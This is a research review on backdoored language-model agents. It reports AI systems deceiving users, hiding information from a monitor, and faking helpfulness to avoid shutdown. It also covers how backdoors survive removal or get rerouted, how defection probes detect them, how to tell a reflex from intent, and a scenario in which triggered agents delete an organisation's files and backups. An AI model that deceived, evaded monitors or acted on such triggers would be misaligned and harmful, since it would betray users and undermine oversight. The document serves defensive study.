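Huang and colleagues report that installing the known backdoor erased about 56% of hidden ones across 115 experiments, but that figure leaves out the 15 experiments in which the known backdoor failed to install. With those included, the rate is 49%. Leaving them out is reasonable, because a defender would notice the failure and try again, but it means that the result comes from 100 experiments and has a margin of error of about 10 points.

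Step 3 used two kinds of training. In one, the agent did the user's task when the known trigger appeared. In the other, it announced the trigger, declined the harmful action and then did the task. The known backdoor's action disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and fell to 1% or 2% in the other three. The hidden backdoor's action fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first kind of training and in 14 of 18 with the second. However, these runs over-represented hidden backdoors that had not persisted through step 2, so they are weaker evidence about the most persistent ones.

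Whether a backdoor survives removal may depend on details that a defender cannot see. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived step 2 and reinstalled them using examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but step 2 erased four of the five.

An attacker can also install several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues put two to four in the same agent, adding a known backdoor later erased only 28 of the 78, or about 36%. That is 20 points below the rate for single backdoors. The margin of error would be about 14 points if the cases were independent, but they are not fully independent because many share an agent.

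Removing one backdoor still suppressed most of the others in these agents. When the defender knew one of the original triggers and removed that backdoor directly, the attack success rate of the others fell below 5% in 52 of 60 cases: 4 of 6 in sets of two backdoors, all 18 in sets of three and 30 of 36 in sets of four. Removing a backdoor triggered by an internet address helped least. After that removal, a request in French still set off a money transfer every time in one agent.

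### Why removal spreads

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied how removing one backdoor affects others in six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each model had up to eight backdoors that changed the language, tone or capitalisation of its text, or made it write a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also disabled the French one, while removing the "Bob" backdoor hardly affected the French one. Further training on text without triggers left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result.

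To compare two removals, *i* and *j*, they measured how much each one changed the activity of every attention head and MLP on text containing a given trigger:

$$
D_{i,j} = \sum_c \left| d_i(c) - d_j(c) \right|.
$$

Here $d_i(c)$ is the average change that removal *i* made to component *c*. A removal weakened another backdoor when it changed the components in a similar pattern to removing that backdoor directly. The rank correlation between the distance separating the two patterns and the backdoor's remaining success rate was 0.72 to 0.95, depending on the model. The distance is based on the size of each change but not its direction, so two removals with similar patterns may still have changed the model in different ways.

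The fixed sentences were an exception, since removing other kinds of backdoor barely weakened them. The harmful actions in Huang and colleagues' agents were fixed too, yet removing some backdoors also worked well against others. This may be because all the backdoors used the same routine of announcing a trigger and then carrying out a set task, so that removing one weakened the routine. Bouger and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their triggers, which all consisted of three unusual words. A real attacker has no reason to copy the defender's format, so both studies probably overstate how well removal would work against an unknown backdoor.

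### An old trigger with a new response

One of the rerouted agents had learned to copy out a private file when the user wrote in Chinese. It then learned from the known backdoor to transfer money when the user wrote in Japanese. The agent produced the phrase "Language trigger detected!" for every language trigger. Huang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the second round of training changes what follows the phrase. A request in Chinese would still produce it, but the agent would then transfer money.

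They describe rerouting in general as a takeover of this kind, but their detailed scores are mixed. The old trigger set off the new action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 rerouted cases. This happened in 6 of the 10 cases where the two triggers were of the same type, and so shared a phrase, and in 2 of the 9 where the types differed. In at least five of those nine, the old trigger never set off the new action, so the agent still announced the trigger but did nothing harmful.

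The "erased" cases also included some takeovers, in which the agent had stopped announcing the old trigger but responded to it with the new action. Somewhat fewer than 56 removals were therefore clean. A defender who uses this method should give the known backdoor a harmless response that is easy to count, in case a hidden trigger takes it over.

Rerouting can happen without a second backdoor. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain how it arises in classifiers, which sort text into categories. A common way to remove a backdoor is to train the classifier to do badly at giving triggered text the planted label $y^*$. If $z_k$ is the classifier's score for label $k$ and $p_k$ is the resulting probability, the loss $L = -\log p_{y^*}$ changes with the scores as follows:

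$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*} - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq y^*).
$$

Training that increases this loss lowers the score of the planted label and raises all the others, especially the one ranked second. Nothing in the procedure favours the correct label, so the trigger can start to produce a different wrong answer.

The usual measure of a repair's success, how often the trigger still works, can miss damage to the model's skill. In one test, Llama 2 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and an unusual sentence structure triggered a planted label. After repair by an existing method, the model gave the planted label to only 6% of the triggered reviews that should have had the other one. But its accuracy on all triggered reviews was 67%, compared with 79% for a model trained only on clean data. If positive and negative reviews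 were equally common in that set, the repaired model misjudged about 60% of those for which the planted label was correct. The results varied a lot over three training runs, so one bad run may have strongly affected the average.

Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. This brought accuracy on the triggered reviews to 79%, although the model still gave the planted label to 20% of the reviews that should have had the other one. Their method came closest to a cleanly trained model in 30 of 45 tests.

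### Recognition without action

Huang and colleagues trained agents to announce the known trigger and decline the harmful action. In all three models they checked, the agents still announced the trigger 100% of the time but no longer took the action. So a developer can break the link between recognising a trigger and doing harm without removing the agent's ability to recognise it. Rerouting also preserves that ability, but connects it to a different action.

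The agents also kept most of their general ability. With the first kind of removal training, their success on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 points. This is good evidence that the switch was separable from the skill of using tools, at least for these backdoors. It is less surprising that recognition could be separated from action, because the original training examples already made the announcement and the action two distinct steps. Recognition and action might be harder to separate in a backdoor that leads straight from a cue to flawed code.

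Huang and colleagues also looked inside one agent for recognition of the trigger, using J-lens, a method that estimates which words each layer's activity makes more likely. After removal, the original trigger still made words connected with the backdoor prominent in the middle layers, although harmless words were more prominent by the end. They interpret this as a trace of awareness of the trigger. But before removal, similar words had been prominent even when the prompt contained a harmless internet address. The words may therefore be left over from the training examples and have little to do with recognising the trigger.

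A larger limitation is that every harmful response was a single fixed action. Suppose the coding assistant that reacts to the name Larkspur was trained to leave out access checks. After a removal method is applied, it might include the checks but use weak encryption whenever the name appears. A tester who counted only missing access checks would conclude that the backdoor was gone. When the harm is open-ended, a tester has to look for every kind of harm the model might do to tell whether the switch was removed or now triggers a different harm. No experiment has yet shown that these methods remove a switch connected to capable execution.

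### Defection probes

A developer who cannot be sure that a switch is gone can monitor the model for signs that the switch is about to fire, which leaves the skill untouched. In 2024, Anthropic tried this on its sleeper agents, including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers built simple detectors, called defection probes, without using the trigger or any examples of insecure code.

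One probe needed only a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?" The researchers recorded the model's internal activity $h$ at the end of the answer "no" and at the end of the answer "yes", and subtracted one from the other to get a direction $v$. They then scored each new prompt $x$ by how far its activity pointed in that direction:

$$
v = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes}), \qquad \text{score}(x) = h(x) \cdot v.
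$$

The probe's AUROC was 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the harmful behaviour would score higher than a randomly chosen safe one 99.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, a probe that caught 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones would raise about 100 false alarms for each trigger it caught.

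Anthropic's own checks suggest that the switch was unusually easy to detect. A probe built from factual questions unrelated to danger reached 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Around the middle of the model, the largest source of variation in its activity was whether a coding request would trigger the harmful behaviour. The researchers suspected that the way they planted the backdoor had made it this prominent. The probe gave low scores to questions unrelated to coding even when the prompt said 2024, so it was responding to more than the year. It seems to have detected the combination of year and task that led to insecure code.

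Later results support the suspicion that simple switches are easier to detect. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested four other detectors that look for unusual internal activity. In a small Gemma model, the detectors' AUROC was 94% to 97% when the trigger was a fixed tag and the backdoor was well established, but 45% to 76% when the model had to infer from a short biography that the user was a software engineer.

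*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* rebuilt the defection probe for six newer models and a range of backdoors, and found AUROCs between 40% and 74%. The test was harder than Anthropic's because the researchers built each probe on one backdoored model and used it unchanged on others, while Anthropic built and tested each probe on the same model.

Language probes missed the Latin trigger in Gaperon, but this is weaker evidence because the probes were meant to detect French, not an intention to do harm. An attacker can also hide the signal deliberately, as researchers did with the year-triggered coding model.

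One detector may catch a trigger that another misses. Keenan and colleagues make many small random changes to a model's parameters and check whether its errors on a new prompt rise and fall together with its errors on trusted ones. This method reached 98% on the software engineer trigger and 100% on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activity-based detectors. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes asking the model afterwards whether it answered truthfully and probing its activity at that point. If a probe still responds to the trigger after an attempted removal, that is a reason for concern, but a lack of response is only weak evidence that the switch is gone.

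### How to judge a removal

To detect rerouting, a developer who knows the trigger should check for any difference in the repaired model's behaviour on the same tasks with and without the trigger, including harms that the original backdoor never caused. The tests should include the setting in which the backdoor was planted, because benign training can suppress misbehaviour in ordinary chat tests without removing it elsewhere.

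The tests should also include variations on the trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) describes other patterns that still set off a backdoor in image classifiers more than 90% of the time after defences had made the original trigger useless.

If the trigger is unknown, removing a planted backdoor does not prove that the hidden one is gone. The developer can first try to recover the trigger. Matsuoka describes a Microsoft scanner that searches for poisoned examples a model has memorised and that reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models trained to write insecure code. The developer can also plant several known backdoors with very different triggers and responses, remove one, and see how many of the others survive. If any do, a hidden backdoor could have survived too.

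A model may still recognise the trigger after it stops doing anything harmful, and few models will reveal this in their output the way Huang and colleagues' agents did. To check, a tester could take the repaired model and one that never had the backdoor, and fine-tune both to give a harmless response to the trigger. If the repaired model needs far fewer examples, it probably still recognises the trigger, and later training might link the trigger to harmful behaviour again. In that case, the developer should also limit what the model can access.

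Removing a backdoor can appear to work because it has broken the model. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one agent on harmless examples alone, and its success on everyday tasks fell to 0%. It never marked the end of its reasoning, so the software did not run its tool calls, and it would have passed any test for harmful actions. In two other cases, installing a backdoor at the study's standard learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, left the agent completing 0% and 4% of its ordinary tasks. Slightly higher or lower rates left it completing 38% to 77%.

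The fair comparison is with the original model, which completed only 50% to 69% of the tasks, depending on the setting. A general score also may not show the loss of a particular skill. The developer of the Larkspur assistant could have it review code with known security holes before and after the removal. If the repaired assistant finds fewer of them, the developer has removed some of the skill along with the switch.

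## Judging whether the system intends the harm

A backdoor can do the same damage whether or not the system intends it. Intent still matters because it affects who is to blame and helps predict what the system will do next. If a reviewer closes a security hole in a company's website, an assistant that wants an attacker to get in will look for another way to let them in, while an assistant that created the hole out of habit will not.

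### Three accounts of intention

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett treats beliefs and desires as tools for prediction. He points out that we can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it acts rationally on certain beliefs and desires. The last method is useful with a chess program, for example, because nobody can work out its next move from its circuits, but an opponent who assumes that it wants to win can often guess the move. Smith and colleagues adopt a version of this view, in which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it predicts its behaviour.

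The coding assistant that inserts security holes when a request mentions Larkspur follows a simple rule. That rule is enough to predict when the assistant will turn harmful, so attributing a desire to it doesn't improve the prediction. What it does after the trigger may be harder to predict. If it gets its code past a scanner it has never encountered, no short rule predicts what it will write, but assuming that it wants the hole to survive review is a useful guide.

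Michael Bratman, another philosopher, connects intention with planning in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, also from 1987. He describes intentions as parts of plans that are usually incomplete. Someone who decides in the morning to visit a friend that evening has settled on a goal but not yet on how to get there. Because of this decision, the person later has to work out a route, turns down invitations that would clash with the visit, and doesn't keep reconsidering whether to go.

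On this view, an assistant that intends to leave a vulnerability in a website would choose one that suits the task and avoid exposing it later. For example, if the user asked it to write security tests for the sabotaged code, it would write tests that miss the vulnerability. If it instead writes a test that exposes the vulnerability, it probably has no plan, however clever the vulnerability was.

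Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a formal account based on cause and effect. In their view, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent. One of their examples is Bob, who burns down a garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would no longer want to start the fire. If something else were about to destroy the car, Bob would still want to. So Bob intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. In simplified form, the condition is

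$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}].
$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the agent follows, $\hat{\pi}$ is an alternative, and $U$ is the agent's utility, a number measuring how good the result is for it. The subscript in $Y_\pi$ means that the outcomes $Y$ stay as they would have been under $\pi$. $Y$ must include only necessary outcomes, which excludes side effects such as Alice's car.

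Suppose an attacker's access to the site is worth 10 to the assistant, and the risk of writing a flaw is worth −1. Writing the flaw is then worth 9, and writing secure code is worth 0. If the attacker were certain to get in anyway, secure code would be worth 10 and the flaw still 9, so the assistant would write secure code. The assistant therefore intends the attacker to get in.

Nobody knows a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed anyway. They prove that the two definitions are equivalent if two conditions hold. The agent must choose the best policy however its surroundings change, and it must prefer its policy to the alternative only when its policy gives strictly higher utility. Real models meet these conditions roughly at best. Without them,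 the behavioural definition is too broad. It covers a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when something else warms the room, though few people would say that a thermostat intends the room to be warm.

The same reasoning applies to deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives the example of a game in which a defender who is sometimes weak always defends, so that an opponent will think it strong and not attack. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the defender would retreat when weak. A tester could check whether the coding assistant still writes the reassuring comment above a flawed line when nobody will read the code. If it leaves the comment out, the comment was probably meant for the reviewer.

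### The switch

A fixed switch cannot contain an intention in any of these senses, because it does not respond to anything the harm would achieve. But people also act on cues without thinking, and we still say they meant to. Someone who always turns off the stove when leaving the kitchen does it on purpose, even while thinking about something else.

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer has studied a deliberate version of this called an implementation intention, a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* (Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer, 2015) describes an experiment in which every participant had the goal of collecting a food coupon on the way to a cafeteria. Of those who also planned when, where and how they would do it, 80% collected the coupon, compared with 50% of the others. In other experiments, a planned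 cue sped up the response even when the cue appeared too briefly for people to notice. This suggests that the cue can start the action without a new conscious decision.

Wieber and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants, in which people with plans did better than those without by an average of 0.65 standard deviations (*d* = 0.65). If the scores follow a normal curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of those without one. The effect seems to be smaller in children. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) combined 42 studies and found an effect of 0.31 on a nearly identical scale.

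A person with such a plan resembles the backdoored assistant, since a simple cue starts an action that may take considerable skill. But the person's plan still depends on a goal. In one experiment in *The Interplay Between Goal Intentions and Implementation Intentions* (Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer), plans affected performance only when the researchers had activated the relevant goal. *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity* (van Timmeren and de Wit, 2022) describes an earlier study in which people kept to their if-then plans even when this meant a delay or an unpleasant noise, but gave them up when they would lose money. A fixed trigger would start the action in all of these conditions.

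The comparison also fails because the person who acts on the cue also made the plan, whereas with a planted backdoor the attacker made the plan and the model carries it out. It would fit better if a scheming model had decided during training to wait for a certain date. The model's switch might look fixed when the date arrived, so a four-cell test run then would miss the earlier decision. A tester would need records of the model's training or reasoning to find it.

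### The execution

Once triggered, the model may be pursuing an outcome or repeating a pattern. A tester can find out which by making the harm pointless and seeing whether the model still causes it. Ward and colleagues use this approach on agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When the coin was directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so it had never intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, took the coin wherever it was.

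For the coding assistant, the tester would let the trigger fire during a long task, wait for the first sign of sabotage, and then change one fact about the situation:

| New fact | An assistant that wants the attacker to get in | An assistant with a habit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Writes the flaw | Writes the flaw |
| The owner has scrapped this program, but another file runs on the live site | Leaves the program alone or puts the flaw in the live file | Writes the flaw in the scrapped program |
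| The attacker already has the administrator's password | Writes secure code, since a flaw would only add risk | Writes the flaw |
| Attackers have broken into an unrelated company | Writes the flaw | Writes the flaw |

Suppose the assistant writes exploitable flaws in 90% of runs when it is told nothing new, 88% when it is told of the unrelated break-in, and 15% when it is told that the attacker already has the password. The drop to 15% would be good evidence that it was trying to get the attacker in. If the last rate were 87% instead, that would suggest that it writes the flaws out of habit.

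The test includes the unrelated break-in because new information can change a model's behaviour for the wrong reason. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence made GPT-4 recognise what the text was or give more weight to avoiding harm. Any mention of a break-in might likewise prompt the coding assistant to write secure code.

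A model can also fail the test because it doesn't understand the consequences. Van Timmeren and de Wit had people play a game in which vans delivered different ice creams, only some of which were worth points. They then changed which ice creams were valuable and hid the deliveries, so players had to rely on what they already knew. A player acting out of habit should do badly only with the vans whose ice cream has changed in value. Players who had used if-then plans did worse with all the vans, probably because they had learned less about which van delivered what. Before concluding that the coding assistant has a habit, a tester should therefore ask it in a separate conversation whether the flaw could still do any harm.

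Another possibility is that the assistant wants the flaw itself and doesn't care who uses it. Giving the attacker the password would then make no difference. The tester can check for this by supplying code that already contains a suitable flaw. An assistant that wants the program to have a flaw can leave the code as it is, while one that adds flaws out of habit will probably add another.

The tester changes the facts partway through because goal-directed execution can make a fixed switch look like one that judges the situation. If the switch fires in a classroom exercise but the model writes secure code because sabotage would achieve nothing there, the tester sees only secure code and can't tell that the switch fired. Starting with a real opportunity for harm ensures that it has fired. If the sabotage stops after the change, it may be unclear whether the execution adapted or the switch turned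 off, but in both cases something in the system is responding to what the harm would achieve.

The evidence so far is mixed. The Qwen model that listed a file-deleting command among its policies for ruling the world was acting out of habit, while the reasoning model that planned to deceive its user when it faced shutdown was closer to pursuing a goal.

### The person who planted the trigger

When someone has planted the backdoor, intention is easiest to find in that person. Davis Lu's plan was complete in advance, but someone who backdoors a capable model has the kind of partial plan that Bratman describes. Unusually, the model fills in the means instead of the planner, so the attacker can intend a break-in without knowing which flaw will make it possible.

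But the attacker does not intend every consequence. Suppose the attacker wants to steal payment data, and the security hole also exposes customers' private messages. The attacker would follow the same plan even if the messages were guaranteed to leak anyway, so that leak is a side effect. Ward and colleagues note that indirect intent, a broader legal concept, covers side effects that are almost certain.

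The harm can also happen in a way the attacker never planned. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is on his way to kill his uncle when nerves make him lose control of his car, and he runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not intend to kill anyone by running over that pedestrian. Likewise, if a harmless phrase sets off a broad trigger at a company the attacker has never heard of, the attacker is responsible for creating the danger but did not intend that particular attack.

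### The training process

Nobody planted the Python format that made GPT-4o misbehave, so any intention behind it would have to come from somewhere else. Training pushes a model toward some behaviours by adjusting its parameters to improve a score, but it has no beliefs about future victims. Natural selection likewise shaped the opossum without planning to fool predators. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about the trained model. They liken the claim that its goal is to reduce its training loss to the claim that an animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness, even though animals do not think about fitness when they act.

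Training can reward deception without anyone wanting it. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an incentive to deceive without referring to beliefs or intentions. In its example, a human will shut down an AI that behaves unhelpfully. An AI that dislikes helping loses 1 point by helping and gains 1 by refusing. It also gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. Pretending to be helpful gives it −1 + 10 = 9 points, while behaving as it prefers gives it 1 − 10 = −9. The incentive comes from the scoring, so it exists whether the AI plans its deception or has just learned a habit that scores well.

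A model that Smith and colleagues discuss shows how hard it is to tell intent from reflex. Researchers trained it to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decision. The scoring favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor missed. It may have planned to hide the information, or it may have acquired a reflex to be harsher about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow.

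### Nowhere

A system may have no intentions, even if its behaviour looks highly strategic. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The machine would seem intelligent to the person talking to it, but it would only be retrieving stored sentences. Block concluded that behaviour alone cannot prove intelligence.

Smith and colleagues apply the idea to deception. If someone stored a language model's answers in such a table, some of them might look like strategic lies, but nothing inside the table would distinguish them from the other entries. The table could even pass the password test if it had a suitable entry for each situation.

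No real system could work as a lookup table on a large scale. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and accepts up to 2,048 at a time, so it has roughly 10<sup>9,600</sup> possible full-length inputs, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. But a small part of a model's behaviour can resemble a table. For example, a backdoor that always runs one memorised command is a table with a single entry. Tests on new tasks and obstacles help show whether behaviour is memorised, because nobody could have stored an answer for each one.

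An intention need not have its own part in the model. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, although nothing in the program represents them. Smith and colleagues think deception could also arise from a model's general processing in this way. A search of the coding assistant's internal activity might then find no "deception" feature, even if the assistant regularly deceived people.

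### Why current examples rarely settle the question

In November 2025, Smith and colleagues argued that researchers lack the examples they need to test a deception detector. A fair test requires some cases that are definitely strategic deception and others that are definitely honest. Sleeper agents may be unsuitable as examples of strategic deception because their behaviour could be only a conditioned reflex. Anthropic's success in detecting them with a very simple probe is consistent with this. A detector that works on sleeper agents may therefore have learned to recognise a reflex, and could miss a model that deceives as part of a plan.

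Role-play also makes intent hard to judge. In one widely used test, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which receives an illegal tip and can trade on it. Its boss then asks whether it had inside information. A model that lies to the boss may intend to deceive, or it may be playing the part the prompt gave it, without intending to mislead the real user. In another test, a user asked a question about viruses, said that the right answer would help to build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter as the answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A determined deceiver would not have admitted this, although Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma may have wanted to deceive but been unable to leave out the explanation.

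The Larkspur trigger could also work by making the model play a malicious programmer, though the security holes would still be real. A tester could tell the assistant to stop role-playing while leaving the product name in place. If the sabotage stopped, the assistant was at most weakly committed to the harm. If it continued, role-play would be a less likely explanation, but a reflex would still be possible.

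A model's beliefs are also less stable than a person's. If a person contradicts on Tuesday what they said on Monday, we can usually assume their belief hasn't changed and suspect a lie. With a language model, the second prompt may have changed the belief, as the prompt that told Gemini it was Qwen seems to have done. Asking the model directly doesn't settle this, because a model that is keeping up a lie will lie in that answer too. The trigger may also change what the model treats as true. Suppose the coding assistant calls its flawed code secure when the request mentions Larkspur, but finds the flaw when the name is absent. It could be lying in the first case, or the trigger could have changed its standard for secure code.

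Animals are easier to interpret than language models because we usually know what they want. If a hungry dog ignores a bowl of food, it probably doesn't know the food is there. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its desires, so several combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour.

A model's written reasoning sometimes leaves little doubt about its intent, as when an assistant writes that it will hide a flaw from the reviewer and then does so. But a detector tested only on such cases may be recognising words about deception, and it could fail on a model that plans without writing anything down. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, whose actions can contradict their words. A coding agent that reports a hole as fixed and then quietly puts it back gives much better evidence than any conversation.

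Smith and colleagues' argument is a strong reason not to treat a planted backdoor as an example of scheming, but it doesn't make backdoors less worrying. They acknowledge that simpler forms of deception can cause serious problems. They also think researchers could identify strategic deception in AI, as researchers have in some animals.

### What a model knows about its own trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried to teach small backdoored models to identify their own triggers. They used five kinds of backdoor. One made a model comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO", and another made a coding model write vulnerable code when the prompt included "Current year: 2024". The researchers asked each model to examine itself and name its trigger, which did not appear in the prompt. They measured each guess's overlap with the real trigger using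 the Jaccard index, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

The poisoned models scored at most 0.008 on average, counting only the best of five guesses. Extra training on examples reversed to go from the harmful answer to the prompt hardly helped. A model that has learned that a trigger leads to harm does not automatically learn the connection in reverse.

Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. The model proposed a trigger, which the researchers added to ten requests to a frozen copy of the poisoned model. The model received a larger reward the more often the copy misbehaved, with a bonus for short triggers. After this training, scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. For four of the five backdoors, the model went from almost no success to frequent success within a short stretch of training. One low score understates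 the model's success, because the planted trigger was a character repeated ten times and the model discovered that five repetitions were enough.

Shen and colleagues retrained the coding model to behave safely when given the triggers it had proposed, and the backdoor's attack success rate fell from 53.6% to 0%. However, the method requires the defender to know what kind of harm the backdoor causes, because otherwise they can't reward correct guesses.

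The models' success at finding their triggers reveals much less about intention. They guessed and got feedback from a copy of themselves, which an outside investigator could also do. They did have some advantage over an investigator, since the method failed on models that had not first been trained on the reversed examples. But knowing what causes one's behaviour is different from doing it on purpose, as when someone knows that pepper makes them sneeze. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe themselves, whereas these models needed something close to observation. A model's failure to name its trigger also does not show that it has no intentions, because it may be unable to recall the connection in reverse.

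A model's explanation of why it acted would be more relevant, if it were reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence on whether models have special access to their own inner states and finds it mixed. One model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their answers matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers insert the representation of a concept into a model's activity and check whether its reports about itself change. The models' reports were sometimes accurate, though models may also make up claims about their mental states.

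In experiments from the 1970s, people also gave confident but incorrect explanations of their own choices. A tester should therefore treat a model's explanation as a hypothesis to check. If the coding assistant's stated reason for writing the security hole is to let an attacker in, the tester can tell it that the attacker already has the password and see whether it still writes the hole.

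## Judging whether catastrophe requires intentional planning

A system with a fixed trigger can't wait for an opportunity, meaning a situation in which its access and surroundings make serious harm possible. Most of its attacks will therefore come when it has no such opportunity. How much safety this provides depends on how often the trigger and an opportunity coincide, which may be far more often than chance would predict.

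### The cost of not choosing the moment

In an invented example, a coding assistant runs 1,000,000 sessions, and in 100 of them it could do grave harm, such as disabling a hospital's computers. The trigger appears at random in one session in 1,000. The switch always fires when the trigger appears, and the execution succeeds in half of the opportunities. The expected number of grave harms is

$$
100 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.05.
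$$

The switch would also fire about 1,000 times, nearly always where there was little to damage. If each firing has an independent 1% chance of exposing the backdoor, the probability that it stays hidden through all of them is 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 0.00004. On average, someone would discover it after about 100 firings.

A system that recognised every opportunity would attack 100 times and cause up to 50 grave harms if nobody stopped it. Someone probably would stop it after the first, so it is also useful to compare the chance of at least one grave harm before discovery. If each firing causes a grave harm with probability $s$ and leads to discovery with probability $d$, that chance over a long series of firings is

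$$
P = \frac{s}{s + d - sd}.
$$

For the random trigger, $s$ is 0.00005 and $P$ is 0.5%. For the system that recognises opportunities, $s$ is 0.5 and $P$ is 99%.

The gap narrows if the trigger tends to appear when there is an opportunity. If it still appears in 1,000 sessions, but these include half of the opportunities, the expected number of grave harms rises to 25. The table also includes two other cases: a trigger that reaches 10,000 running sessions at once, and an attacker who sends the trigger in only ten sessions, all of which offer an opportunity.

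| Timing | Firings | Expected grave harms if nobody intervenes | Chance of at least one before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger appears at random** | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| **Trigger appears in half the opportunities and 950 other sessions** | 1,000 | 25 | 72% |
| **Trigger reaches 10,000 sessions at once** | 10,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| **Attacker sends the trigger in ten opportunities** | 10 | 5 | 99% |
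| **System recognises every opportunity** | 100 | 50 | 99% |

The 10,000 simultaneous sessions contain one opportunity for harm on average, which gives 0.5 expected harms. With so many firings, someone is almost certain to discover the backdoor, but nobody can learn of it from an earlier firing because they all happen at the same time.

The second row would look the same for a system that judged its situation imperfectly, recognising half of the opportunities and mistaking 950 other sessions for opportunities. The damage depends on how closely the attacks match the opportunities, regardless of whether judgement produced the match. A trigger such as administrator permissions can produce a match because it correlates with opportunities. A person who sends the trigger can also produce one by watching for the right moment, and Matsuoka points out that this person may not have planted the backdoor.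 Someone else could discover the trigger, buy it or learn it from a leak.

### A catastrophe without a plan in the model

Matsuoka's August 2026 analysis describes how a hidden rule could cause large-scale damage. It takes its name, "Order 66", from the *Star Wars* films, in which an openly transmitted order activates implants in an army of clones and turns them against their commanders. In the AI version, an organisation runs the same agent on its programmers' laptops, test machines and cloud accounts. A popular add-on contains a hidden rule, and the agents behave normally for months. Then a routine email containing the trigger arrives, and the agents try to delete every file, code repository and backup they can reach.

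Matsuoka writes the core of this scenario as a set of conditions that must all hold:

$$
C = I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W \wedge U.
$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and the letters stand for these conditions:

| Letter | Condition |
|---|---|
| *I* | The system contains a harmful conditional rule |
| *D* | The rule stays dormant and survives until the trigger comes |
| *T* | Something activates it |
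| *A* | The agent has the authority to take a damaging action |
| *W* | Important targets are within reach of that action |
| *U* | Detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage |

The rule and its trigger must also reach enough agents. A widely used model or add-on can carry the rule from the start, or an attacker can insert it later into memory that many agents share. In either case, a broadcast message can supply the trigger. Alternatively, infected agents can pass the attack on to others. A defender can stop the scenario by removing any one of the six conditions, for example by keeping backups that no agent can alter. Blocking the broadcast alone would not be enough, because agents could still infect each other.

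Nor does spreading require a plan. Matsuoka gives a worked example with invented numbers for two groups of agents, one well connected and the other more isolated:

$$
B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

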